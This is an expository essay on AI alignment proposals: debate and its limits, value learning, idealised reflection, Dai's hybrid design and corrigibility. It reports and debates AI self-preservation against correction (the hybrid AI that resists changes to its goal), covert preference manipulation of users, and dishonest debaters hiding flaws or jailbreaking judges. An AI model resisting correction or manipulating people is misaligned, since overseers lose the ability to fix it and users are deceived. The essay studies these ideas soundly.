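Irving and colleagues noted that a debate has to converge. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the method isn't working. Dai suspected that philosophical debates might not converge. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he compared mathematics to NP, because a proof settles the matter, perhaps after a couple more rounds to find and fix mistakes. In philosophy, people keep adding counterarguments while disagreeing about how to judge them, and he thought it possible that no fixed number of rounds would settle every question.

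Taken literally, this doesn't put philosophy beyond the reach of debate, because PSPACE already allows longer debates for longer questions. Philosophy would be out of reach if the number of rounds had no manageable limit, and Dai's comparison with a machine that can always change its answer implies that it has none. Bob can refute the claim that a program runs forever by showing the step at which it stops, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every program. Similarly, in 1962, a year before Gettier published his counterexamples, a judge who heard a long debate about knowledge would probably have thought the question settled.

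Dai didn't prove any of this. Placing a problem in a complexity class requires defining exactly what the questions are and which answers are correct, and nobody has done that for philosophy. Centuries of disagreement might mean that the questions need many rounds of debate, but they might also mean that philosophers judge arguments badly or that some questions have no answer.

When a debate can't finish, an agent can admit ignorance instead of giving a false answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that can defend this admission, for instance by showing that the argument would take more rounds than the debate allows. But debate would be useless if agents could always win by saying that nobody can be certain. On philosophical questions, it is more dangerous for agents to admit ignorance too rarely than too often, and developers might not notice the first mistake, though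 they would notice the second.

### Speeding up what is easy to check

The third idea in Dai's post of 13 December 2018 was that several approaches to alignment would mostly speed up progress on problems like those low in the polynomial hierarchy. This would be bad if philosophical problems are higher up or outside the hierarchy, or if people don't know how to turn them into problems that are easy to check. New technology could then arrive long before anyone had worked out how to use it well.

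A reader thought that this shouldn't be a problem with an aligned AI. Dai asked him to imagine a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is very good at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. If several nations had access to it, he argued, they would probably get the weapons sooner than they would without AI, even though everyone would prefer that nobody had them. He accepted that an unaligned AI might be worse still. As one remedy, he suggested an AI that is especially good at reaching agreements with other AIs, so that they could agree not to develop the weapons.

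This worry depends on the same unproved claim about where philosophy belongs. If the analogy holds, it applies more to ordinary reinforcement learning than to debate, because adding rounds is supposed to let debate handle harder problems.

### What the judge has to understand

A person has to judge the debate, however many rounds it has. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice starts with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may not be able to win with the truth. Belief bias might lead Anna to reject the objection about forgotten wishes. Irving and colleagues suggested using the majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly. In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to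 work on AI safety, since researchers can't learn how well people judge debates by studying only machines.

The judge may also lack the necessary concepts. For example, combining several pieces of evidence correctly may require understanding probability. A debater who wants to use an unfamiliar method must first convince the judge that it is sound, and Irving and colleagues thought this might be impossible. The judge of a mathematical argument can at least check that each step follows the rules, but debaters arguing about how to do philosophy disagree about the rules themselves.

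### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges, including debates about physics. They had found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning was convenient, so they added a rule that lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know where the debate has gone since. But they had no solution for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few false steps that neither debater can find.

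Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number too large for the debaters to factor. A quick test shows it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. In the earlier example, Bob won because he could count the primes and knew which half was wrong. Here, if the honest debater has an even chance of choosing correctly each time they divide the range, the chance of choosing correctly 20 times in a row is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. On almost every other path, the dishonest debater ends up defending a true statement.

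Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why the mistake is so hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To construct a dishonest one, a debater starts with a wrong answer and picks a relevant claim that would help support it, choosing one with about an even chance of being true. After repeating this many times, the debater has a set of plausible claims and doesn't know which of them are false. Honest arguments can look much the same. In two of them, Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of the steps and already had about 30. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the honest side.

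If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20 at random, the judge has only a 2 per cent chance of finding the false step. Otherwise, the judge sees the same thing as if the argument were sound: 20 correct steps, one debater who says that the rest are probably fine, and another who says that there is probably a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust answers only to problems in a much smaller class called MA, which is similar to NP except that the checker may use random numbers. Adding rounds would then lose most of its theoretical benefit, and debate would again be limited to roughly the easily checked problems in Dai's third idea.

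Zeno argued that Achilles could never overtake the tortoise, and people knew this was false long before anyone could find the flaw in the argument. They could watch a race, but no similar observation would expose a long, faulty argument that a simulated creature can't suffer.

### Prover-estimator debate and stable arguments

Later work tried to reward honest debaters even when their computing power is limited. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates of this kind, in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected score. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. As UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* explains, Alice, the prover, divides her conclusion into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. In older versions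 of debate, Alice could win by hiding a flaw that Bob couldn't identify, which the new scoring is meant to prevent.

Debate requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion, such as the answer from a large amplification tree, depends on 1,000 independent claims that must all be true. If each claim has a probability of 0.999, the conclusion has a probability of only about 37 per cent, but if each has a probability of 0.9999, it is about 90 per cent. Nobody judging a single claim could reliably tell 0.999 from 0.9999, yet the conclusion depends on which is correct. By contrast, a conclusion based on the average of 1,000 measurements would barely change if each measurement were slightly off.

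Some of the philosophical questions that Dai cares about seem to be unstable. In the earlier calculation about other universes, a one in a billion chance was worth 1,000 times everything our own universe could offer. If the chance is one in ten trillion, it is worth only a tenth as much as our universe, so changing the probability by less than one in a billion reverses the comparison. The method is supposed to give no answer to unstable questions. That is safer than giving a false answer, but people would still have to decide what to do.

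### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier experiments and reports mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it didn't consistently work better than having the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of several oversight methods, though all of them worked less well as the supervised AI became stronger.

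Carro and colleagues ran five new experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants picked the statement they believed before reading the debate and again afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

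Guessing would be right half the time, so the judges did only slightly better than chance even after a debate. They started about ten points below the comparison group and finished about nine points above it, so some of the improvement may be due to a poor start. Combining several people's answers by weighted vote, much as Irving and colleagues had suggested, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Confidence was also informative, since people who were at least 75 per cent confident after reading the debate were right 74 per cent of the time across the debate and group discussion experiments.

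AI judges matter because people don't have time to judge every debate in training. When Carro and colleagues assigned AI judges no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. They also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts after instructing some to start from true beliefs and others from false ones. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges who started from true beliefs gave up the correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while minority judges who started from false beliefs adopted it only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Discussion among copies can therefore lead judges to abandon correct answers, which is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on many copies of one judge.

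All of these questions had known answers, which the researchers needed to count the judges' mistakes. The results are some evidence that debate can correct false beliefs about facts, but they are much less informative about philosophy. If a debate changed Anna's mind about whether a forgotten wish counts, the researchers would have no answer key, so they couldn't check whether her judgement had improved or whether her confidence was a good guide.

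### The safety case and Dai's reply to it

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a sketch of one in May 2025. In the sketch, an AI agent trained using debate does AI research in an offline data centre, for example for 12 hours at a time. The agent should give the same answers as an imaginary computation $M$, which works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each line. Random errors by the judge should average out. But if people are systematically wrong about something, $M$ may be wrong too, and a perfect debate would then reproduce the mistake.

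UK AISI expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest conditions to meet, and said that the overall argument wasn't strong with current techniques. The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgements, which removes many of those that worried Dai, though it may be hard to remove them all. A year later, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research itself contains many tasks with no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

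In a comment on the sketch on 8 May 2025, Dai worried that the debates would push human judges, real or simulated, outside the conditions in which their judgement works. A debater might ask about something the judge had never considered, and the judge would answer in confusion or need a long time to think it through. A debater might also find a statement that works on the judge like a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules.

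Irving, one of the sketch's authors, broadly agreed. He hoped to find a form of debate that reports uncertainty when questions differ too much from those people usually get right. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* takes up this problem by treating the judge as a function that gives each question a range of possible answers, some systematically wrong. Irving admitted that if too many important questions fell outside the safe range, the method wouldn't be competitive with other ways of building AI.

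He also suggested turning parts of philosophy into formal theories, so that judges would have less to decide. Dai replied that people can't quickly become confident in such theories. Decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a formal account of ideal prediction, looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. Irving compared them to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works over a wide range. Dai answered that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories work, and that an AI using Newton's laws for every physics question could fail disastrously, especially if it had adversaries.

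Another commenter thought that the dispute mixed two kinds of question. Some questions, in technical subjects as well as in philosophy, have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. Others, including those in ethics and decision theory, have no true answer in his view, so people have to decide what they want. He saw making that decision as a separate problem from making debate work. Dai would probably reject this division, since he hopes that there is a standard by which some answers to the second kind of question are mistaken.

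Finally, Irving suggested that a judge can know where the old theory has been tested without knowing the correct one. The AI debaters could then agree that the old theory doesn't answer a particular question, even if they privately knew a better theory that they couldn't explain to the judge. People would have to do without some of what their AIs know. Irving acknowledged that this would be unacceptable if competing AIs gained a decisive advantage from the better theory. Dai had described a similar danger in 2018, when he predicted that people who are unsure of their values would lose influence to people who aren't.

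## Value learning: inferring what people want when their judgement is faulty

Amplification and debate treat a person's judgement as final. If every copy of $H$ thinks a forgotten wish doesn't count, the method has no better standard to check that answer against. Value learning seems to avoid this problem because it treats what people say and do as evidence of what they want. An AI that knew how tiredness or flattery affects people could conclude that someone had chosen badly and help her get what she actually wanted, but it would first have to tell her wishes apart from her mistakes.

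### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an AI can't do this just by watching people, however long it watches. They describe a person with two components. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to every action in every situation, according to how much she values it. The planner $p$ is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including her intelligence, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, which is the complete list of what she does in each situation:

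$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The AI observes only $\pi$ and must infer $R$ from it. This is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are.

Suppose Tom can choose an apple or a doughnut twice a day. He always takes the apple at noon and the doughnut at four. Here are three pairs of planner and reward that fit his behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Value of the doughnut at four | Value of the apple at four | How an AI would help at four |
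|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: Tom picks what he values most | +1 | −1 | Bring him a doughnut |
| Anti-rational: Tom picks what he values least | −1 | +1 | Hide the doughnuts |
| Fixed habit: Tom does the same thing whatever he values | 0 | 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to him |

The same planners explain why Tom eats the apple at noon if the first reward function favours the apple then, the second favours the doughnut, and the third is still zero. Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that Tom wants to eat apples all day but his willpower fails when he is tired. Nothing he does is evidence for this explanation over the others.

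More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either, because it would improve the AI's predictions of Tom, and all of these explanations already predict him perfectly. This answers a common argument that a superintelligent AI will work out people's preferences by itself if its developers give it a reason to.

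Such a tie would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data will ever separate two theories that always make the same predictions, but people can use either one. The choice matters for preferences because an AI acts on them, and the first two rows of the table call for opposite actions.

The possible loss is large, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the results an AI could achieve for Tom range from −10 to 10 when measured by $R$, and its plan achieves 4. If $R$ is right, the AI has fallen 6 points short of the best result. If Tom's real values are $-R$, the best result was the one that $R$ scores as −10, so the AI has fallen 14 points short. In general, if $V$ is the plan's result by the standard of $R$, the two losses are

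$$(V_{\max}-V) + (V-V_{\min}) = V_{\max}-V_{\min}.$$

So whatever the AI does, at least one of them must be half the full range or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits Tom must contain enough information to reproduce his whole policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy alone.

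The pairs in the table come close to that minimum. The program for the fixed habit needs the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. The program for the rational planner needs the policy, a rule that gives a point to whatever Tom does, and an instruction to choose the action with the most points. The anti-rational version adds two minus signs.

The fourth explanation needs much more detail, because it has to specify when Tom is too tired to resist, how strongly tiredness affects him, and whether it affects him more with doughnuts than with crisps. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In one experiment, the number came from people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include the size of this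 bias for each product and each person.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the trivial ones, but give only qualitative reasons. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward barely changes a pair's complexity. Even if an AI found the right values, it would therefore have no reason based on simplicity to prefer them to their exact opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest description, but only if they already knew which pair was right.

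### Deciding what counts as a mistake

An AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. If developers tell it to assume that people choose worse when they are tired, it can favour the fourth explanation of Tom's behaviour, but it couldn't have learned that assumption from watching him. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

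Inverse reinforcement learning already contains an assumption of this kind. Researchers often suppose that people are rational but make random slips, so that the probability of choosing an action $a$ grows with its value:

$$P(a) \propto e^{R(a)}.$$

If Tom takes the doughnut on 95 per cent of afternoons, this formula implies that he values it $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9 units, more than the apple. The more often his willpower fails, the more certain the AI becomes that he prefers doughnuts. The formula works well for random errors, but human errors are often systematic.

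People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, and they hoped researchers could find a small set of these and let the AI learn the rest from data. But this agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values.

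These disagreements bring back the problem of the unreliable overseer. Whoever writes the assumptions has to know what counts as a mistake, and in hard cases this is a philosophical question. Suppose a woman gives her savings to a religious movement. One developer may see this as devotion and another as manipulation, and an AI built by the second might try to "correct" her. The paper also proposes defining manipulation as pushing someone into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function. This could help with Dai's problem of telling manipulation from information, but an AI can apply the definition only after it has identified the reward function.

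### Armstrong's plan for putting preferences together

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for deliberately building such assumptions into an AI. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other approaches.

Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models, so an AI has to know something about what goes on in their heads. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Tom might think he would be healthier if he ate less sugar, and this thought counts as a preference even if he never acts on it. Armstrong acknowledged that defining preferences this way is a choice, which nothing in the universe compels anyone to make. But the definition does avoid the earlier result, which applies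 only to an AI that relies on behaviour.

The AI would find these preferences partly by asking short hypothetical questions. Armstrong wanted them short because a long conversation can create new preferences. To work out what a thought refers to, the AI would check which variables in the person's head reliably predict which things in the world.

The AI would then extend the partial preferences to situations the person hasn't considered, give each a weight, and add them up. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the AI as starting with the person's preferences about her own preferences and working down, changing the procedure after each level. Suppose Tom's craving for a doughnut has a weight of 6 and his wish to be healthy has a weight of 5, so the craving outweighs the wish. If he also wants to be ruled less by his cravings, and this halves the craving's weight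 to 3, his wish to be healthy outweighs it.

The result is a utility function, a single scale on which the AI can rank every possible future. Armstrong chose this form mainly because he expected it to remain stable when an AI modifies itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this way of thinking, arguing that some values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale exists for comparing them, and that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values. Adding up weights seems harmless for Tom's snack, but it is much less clear that there is a right number for how much safety makes up for ignoring Anna's father's wish to stay at home.

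### Dai's objection to extending preferences by machine learning

Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences to all possible situations, "with all the usual current problems". Dai didn't understand how this was even close to possible. He valued the existence of positive conscious experiences, but extending this preference would require telling whether any given physical system contains a mind that is having one, which nobody knows how to do. Dai again proposed understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to teach it to an AI.

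Armstrong replied that this difficulty belonged to an earlier step, where the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to. He agreed that standard machine learning wasn't up to that step yet. His reply moves the problem to a different part of the plan but doesn't make it easier. Armstrong's method for that step relies on what people associate with a concept. For example, people who prefer "natural" products often associate the word with health, tradition and low pollution, so an AI could look for those things in places where "natural" no longer means much. With consciousness, the associated features no longer occur together in the cases Dai asks about. The creatures in Dai's evolving game might avoid damage and call for help but have no body or brain, and the AI can't tell from the associations which of these features matters.

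Another reader asked how anyone could be confident that the finished procedure would capture what people care about. Armstrong answered that he had argued for this in most of the agenda, though it needed more research. He expected the procedure to avoid obvious disasters because it would include people's strong preferences against them. If combining Tom's views on pain and freedom produced a plan to kill everyone, his preference that nobody do this would count heavily against the plan. This protects people from outcomes they can already recognise as terrible, but it doesn't protect a species of simulated creatures if people have never thought about whether those creatures can suffer.

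Armstrong also suggested that if people were confident the utility function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences to match it. When a reader asked why, Armstrong answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that if a machine told them what they truly wanted, they would probably reject the answer and insist on something slightly different. The reader thought that people who discovered the manipulation would rebel even more. If the procedure had made a philosophical mistake, the manipulation would also spread that mistake to the only people who might have noticed it.

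### Learning what people want for one task

Narrow value learning is meant to avoid the problem by inferring only what people want for the task at hand. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah wrote that ambitious value learning is especially hard because people haven't yet developed standards for judging situations nobody has seen. Narrow value learning doesn't have to generalize to unfamiliar conditions.

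The simplest form of value learning is imitation, which limits the AI to what its supervisor can do. An AI can go further if it learns from her judgements of its behaviour, since she can often recognise a good result that she couldn't achieve herself. Inferring rewards can also help. A commenter imagined a person who does X half the time and Y the other half, and an AI that can reproduce X but not Y. If the AI copies the person, it will fail whenever it attempts Y, which is half the time, but if it infers a reward, it can learn that X is good enough and always do X. In a narrow domain like this, it doesn't have to settle whether the person really prefers X.

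Shah didn't see a sharp boundary between narrow and ambitious value learning. An AI that learns which foods someone likes works in a very small domain, while one that learns her life goals and helps her achieve them works in a much larger one. If the domain includes every possible situation, the AI does everything an ambitious value learner would do. Narrow learning therefore avoids the difficulty only while the domain stays narrow, and a powerful AI could push people out of that domain by changing the world around them.

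One commenter doubted that an AI could learn people's intermediate goals in new conditions without knowing their ultimate ones. Judging how valuable a resource is, for instance, is hard without some idea of what people will use it for. Shah expected the AI to have a rough idea of people's ultimate goals. It would probably know that people don't want to die, prefer happiness to suffering, and want conscious life to continue, even if nobody could turn this into a function for it to maximise. He hoped that an AI that knew this much could behave much like a corrigible one.

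Shah also expected some contradictions in people's preferences to be too hard for them to resolve correctly when the AI asked. A commenter suggested that the AI could take only actions that every reasonable resolution allows. Shah thought this might be enough for a while, but expected people to make little progress if they never resolved the contradictions, especially once they began to settle space. There may also be cases, such as Dai's evolving game, where no action is allowed by every reasonable resolution.

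### Asking what people would think under better conditions

A different approach defines the AI's goal by what people would conclude if they could think properly. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It then acts where those extrapolated wishes agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "indirect normativity" for approaches like this. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

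*Indirect decision theory* puts the idea as a utility function. For a possible world $w$,

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after idealised reflection}.$$

The AI can estimate the result of the reflection without carrying it all out before acting, just as someone can tell that the product of two huge even numbers is even without multiplying them. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely. He thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

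With idealisation, the AI no longer needs to divide Tom's behaviour into values and errors, because it can predict what Tom would say after thinking carefully. However, the designers must still decide what counts as careful thinking. As one commenter noted, there is no standard way to scale a human up, so someone has to decide which changes would make a person wiser and which would only make him different. If the designers make Tom more intelligent but leave him just as vain, he may become very good at defending views that flatter him.

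### Dai's hybrid proposal

In his post of 13 December 2018, Dai suggested combining idealised humans with learning from real ones. Idealised humans could be whole-brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of particular people's brains. They would live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. There they wouldn't meet situations they weren't ready for, and powerful outsiders couldn't manipulate them. The proposal has three steps:

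1. The designers give the AI a final goal that refers to the idealised people, such as carrying out the values they would settle on after long reflection.
2. Simulating all of this would take far too much computing power at first. The designers therefore give the AI a hint that it can serve the final goal by learning from real people, through imitation, value learning or some other method.
3. If real people become corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out its plans again directly from the final goal.

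If $U^*$ stands for the values that the idealised people would settle on and $D_t$ for everything the AI has learned from real people by time $t$, the AI acts on its best estimate

$$\hat U_t = \mathbb{E}[\,U^* \mid D_t\,].$$

Real people's wants are evidence about $U^*$ but don't define it. Suppose a new form of entertainment makes almost everyone in a city stop caring about their children. An AI whose goal is to satisfy the residents would help them get more of the entertainment. Dai's AI would consider whether the idealised people would approve, and it could treat the sudden change as a sign that the residents' requests had become poor evidence.

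Shah at first summarised the proposal as having the AI ignore real people once they began to contradict each other a lot. Dai corrected him, pointing out that a corrupting influence might push everyone in the same direction, so that they would all agree. He also wanted the AI to protect itself from real people even before it could detect any corruption.

A commenter described two ways to build something like this from existing ideas. In the first, a program specifies the simulation, and a logical inductor (an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of unfinished computations) predicts its results. The inductor could use statements by real people as evidence. In the second, an amplification tree predicts the results. The people in the tree would ask how a real person's circumstances differ from the idealised ones, and whether someone has corrupted her statements. They would have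 to recognise the signs of corruption themselves.

### Whether idealised people would know enough

Shah thought he would often trust real people in a difficult situation more than idealised people who reasoned about it from far away. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he voluntarily underwent it. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but experiencing it quickly changed his mind. A simulated person who had spent her life in comfort might make the same mistake about pain, poverty or war.

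Christiano answered that an idealised person who thinks an experience would improve her views can choose to have it. Dai agreed, and added that she could wait until she had found a safe way to do so, whereas real people have to face new situations before they are ready. Shah withdrew the claim that he would trust real people more, but still saw a gap, since an idealised person might decline to be waterboarded even when the experience was important for deciding what should happen to others. She could learn what she needs to know, but only if she recognises that something is missing and wants to learn it.

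Other readers of Dai's post doubted that idealised people would be wiser. One argued that they are useful because they can work where real people can't, but that they may otherwise be worse than real people. The simulation could be inaccurate, or the simulated person might stay sane for only an hour. He thought a good enough first version might be able to build more accurate ones, so the early errors need not affect the final result.

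Dai had himself pointed out a deeper difficulty in a comment on one of Shah's earlier posts. Even a carefully designed virtual environment gives people different life experiences, which turn them into different people with different values. A calm and supportive world is also a distributional shift. If Anna spent a thousand years there with no sick relatives, her opinion about her father might be thoughtful but no longer recognisably hers.

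People may not want to reflect either. In a later discussion of a similar design, a commenter observed that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on what earns them status. Some groups reward their members for wanting to freeze their views. If the designers respect this wish, the idealised version of such a person will never reconsider those views. If they override it, they have decided that reflection is better than loyalty, and some real people would reject that decision.

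### The person who suspects a simulation

Christiano accepted that idealisation might unavoidably distort a person in some ways. Vladimir Slepnev had pointed out that a person undergoing it might conclude that she is probably in a simulation. She would have good evidence, because she might be living in a world without danger while someone asks her what should happen to the universe. She could then wonder who is running the simulation and what they want to hear, and answer differently than she would if she thought her world was real.

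Dai added that the simulated person might be selfish. If her selfishness survives reflection, she could favour a future that benefits herself over one that benefits the real person she was copied from. The AI would then carry out her wishes instead of the real person's.

*An argument against indirect normativity* describes another danger of Christiano's 2012 proposal, which is that the person reflecting could encounter "basilisks", ideas that can harm people who think about them. Someone who reflects for thousands of years will encounter many more ideas than anyone has so far, and a virtual environment that protects her from other people's manipulation can't protect her from her own thoughts. One reader agreed that basilisks and some related problems were weaknesses of the approach.

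### Shah's alternative and the cost of refusing correction

Shah was pessimistic about building an AI that could work out what is good better than people can, because people had tried for thousands of years without reaching much agreement. Dai replied that thousands of years of human thought is a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could support, and that an AI could improve on human judgement without being completely correct. Dai was also pessimistic, but because he thought time would run out before anyone could build such an AI.

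Shah hoped instead to train the real supervisors well enough that they no longer had these faults. The AI would learn their patterns of reasoning, including how to judge whether humanity is ready for a new technology. Dai thought this could let a small group of supervisors control which AIs anyone may run, and that so much power might corrupt the supervisors. Shah agreed this might be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled the idea out.

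The hybrid proposal protects against corrupted supervisors, but it has a serious drawback, which is that the AI isn't corrigible. Dai wrote that the AI should resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal, since they might be corrupted in a way that it can't yet detect. A corrigible AI would let them change it. Suppose that after ten years an engineer discovers that a bug makes everyone in the virtual environment slightly too obedient. She tries to correct the goal, and the AI has to decide whether she has found a real fault or has been corrupted. If its final goal refers to the simulation as the designers actually specified it, the AI has no reason to accept the repair even if it believes her.

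An AI that accepts correction fails if the people correcting it are corrupted, but if it refuses correction, nobody can fix a serious mistake its designers made at the start. In another discussion, a commenter illustrated the second danger with Bill, a well-meaning designer who believes that an AI should maximise suffering and whose project would do more harm the better it worked. Nobody expects a designer to choose that goal, but a small error in defining ideal reflection could also be permanent, and the designers who must get that definition right are ordinary people.

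## Building AI that defers to people first and leaving philosophy for later

The main reply to Dai and Zhu is that developers should first build AI that helps people in the way they want help and lets them correct it. People can then study value corruption and philosophy with the AI's assistance, and fix whatever they got wrong at the start. Christiano and Shah both held versions of this view. If they are right, nobody has to understand philosophical reasoning before building the first powerful AI.

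### The person who trains the AI and the person it serves

In December 2018, Shah hoped that careful training could remove the faults of the people who supervise AI. Christiano replied that amplification relies on people in two roles and that this training helps with only one.

Someone has to train the AI to reason corrigibly, because nobody understands that kind of reasoning well enough to program it. Christiano pictured this trainer as an engineer at Google. The user is whoever the finished system helps, such as a visitor to Google's website, and the information about what she really wants exists only in her mind. If MIRI's theoretical work succeeded, programmers might no longer need the trainer, but they would still need the user, because no theory could supply that information.

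Christiano wanted to prepare trainers so that they would fail less often, and to develop methods that still work when they do fail, since he thought most of their faults would remain. Highly trained supervisors can't stand in for millions of users, so he proposed other measures for users. Researchers could study how to deliberate well and what corrupts people's values. Developers could make AI better at helping people clarify what they want. Institutions could change, and even the default settings of a potentially manipulative product might greatly affect how people's values develop. Unusually wise people could also gain more influence, for example by earning others' trust. Christiano expected AI to take over most of this work eventually, but he thought a lot of damage could happen before then.

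Dai was confused about how one AI could be corrigible to both the engineer and the customer, Alice. Christiano explained that the engineer trains a system to answer questions such as "what should the agent do to be corrigible to Alice?" Dai pointed out that this agent isn't corrigible to Alice in the original sense, because Google won't let her modify it or shut it down. It will also refuse to tell her how to hack into a bank. He suggested describing it as helpful within the limits of company policy. Christiano had already accepted that the engineers' imperfect motives would probably make the agent imperfectly corrigible to its users, as with other technologies.

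### Why early mistakes might correct themselves

Christiano's optimism depended on an argument from *Corrigibility* (2017). An ordinary agent builds successors that share its own preferences, so if it starts with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion persists. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it is partly wrong about those preferences, it knows that she would want it to understand them better. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction, meaning a large set of starting points that all lead to the same place. He compared alignment to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas many people thought of it as walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal.

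Christiano argued that an AI shouldn't need to know much to get into the basin of corrigibility. It doesn't need an accurate model of someone's values to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He contrasted this with an AI that accepts correction only to serve the long-term values it thinks it shares with her. If it has those values slightly wrong, it becomes her adversary. He admitted that his argument was informal, and that an AI that learned to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

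In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) doubted that an AI could defer to someone without first working out that person's values. He imagined an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look at every album, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. A representative selection seems fair, but the billionaire may claim to care only about kindness when the valet knows that he also cares about flattery. Or he may be going senile and want to choose as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. It isn't clear which version of him the valet should obey. Armstrong concluded that an AI making powerful, long-term decisions has to solve the problem of human values, and that corrigibility adds little once it has.

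Christiano replied that people could look at what the AI is trying to do. A user can ask it what it wants to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants him to believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions until its answers conflict. An AI that kept manipulating him through this questioning would need an elaborate set of lies, which nobody would mistake for a borderline case of manipulation.

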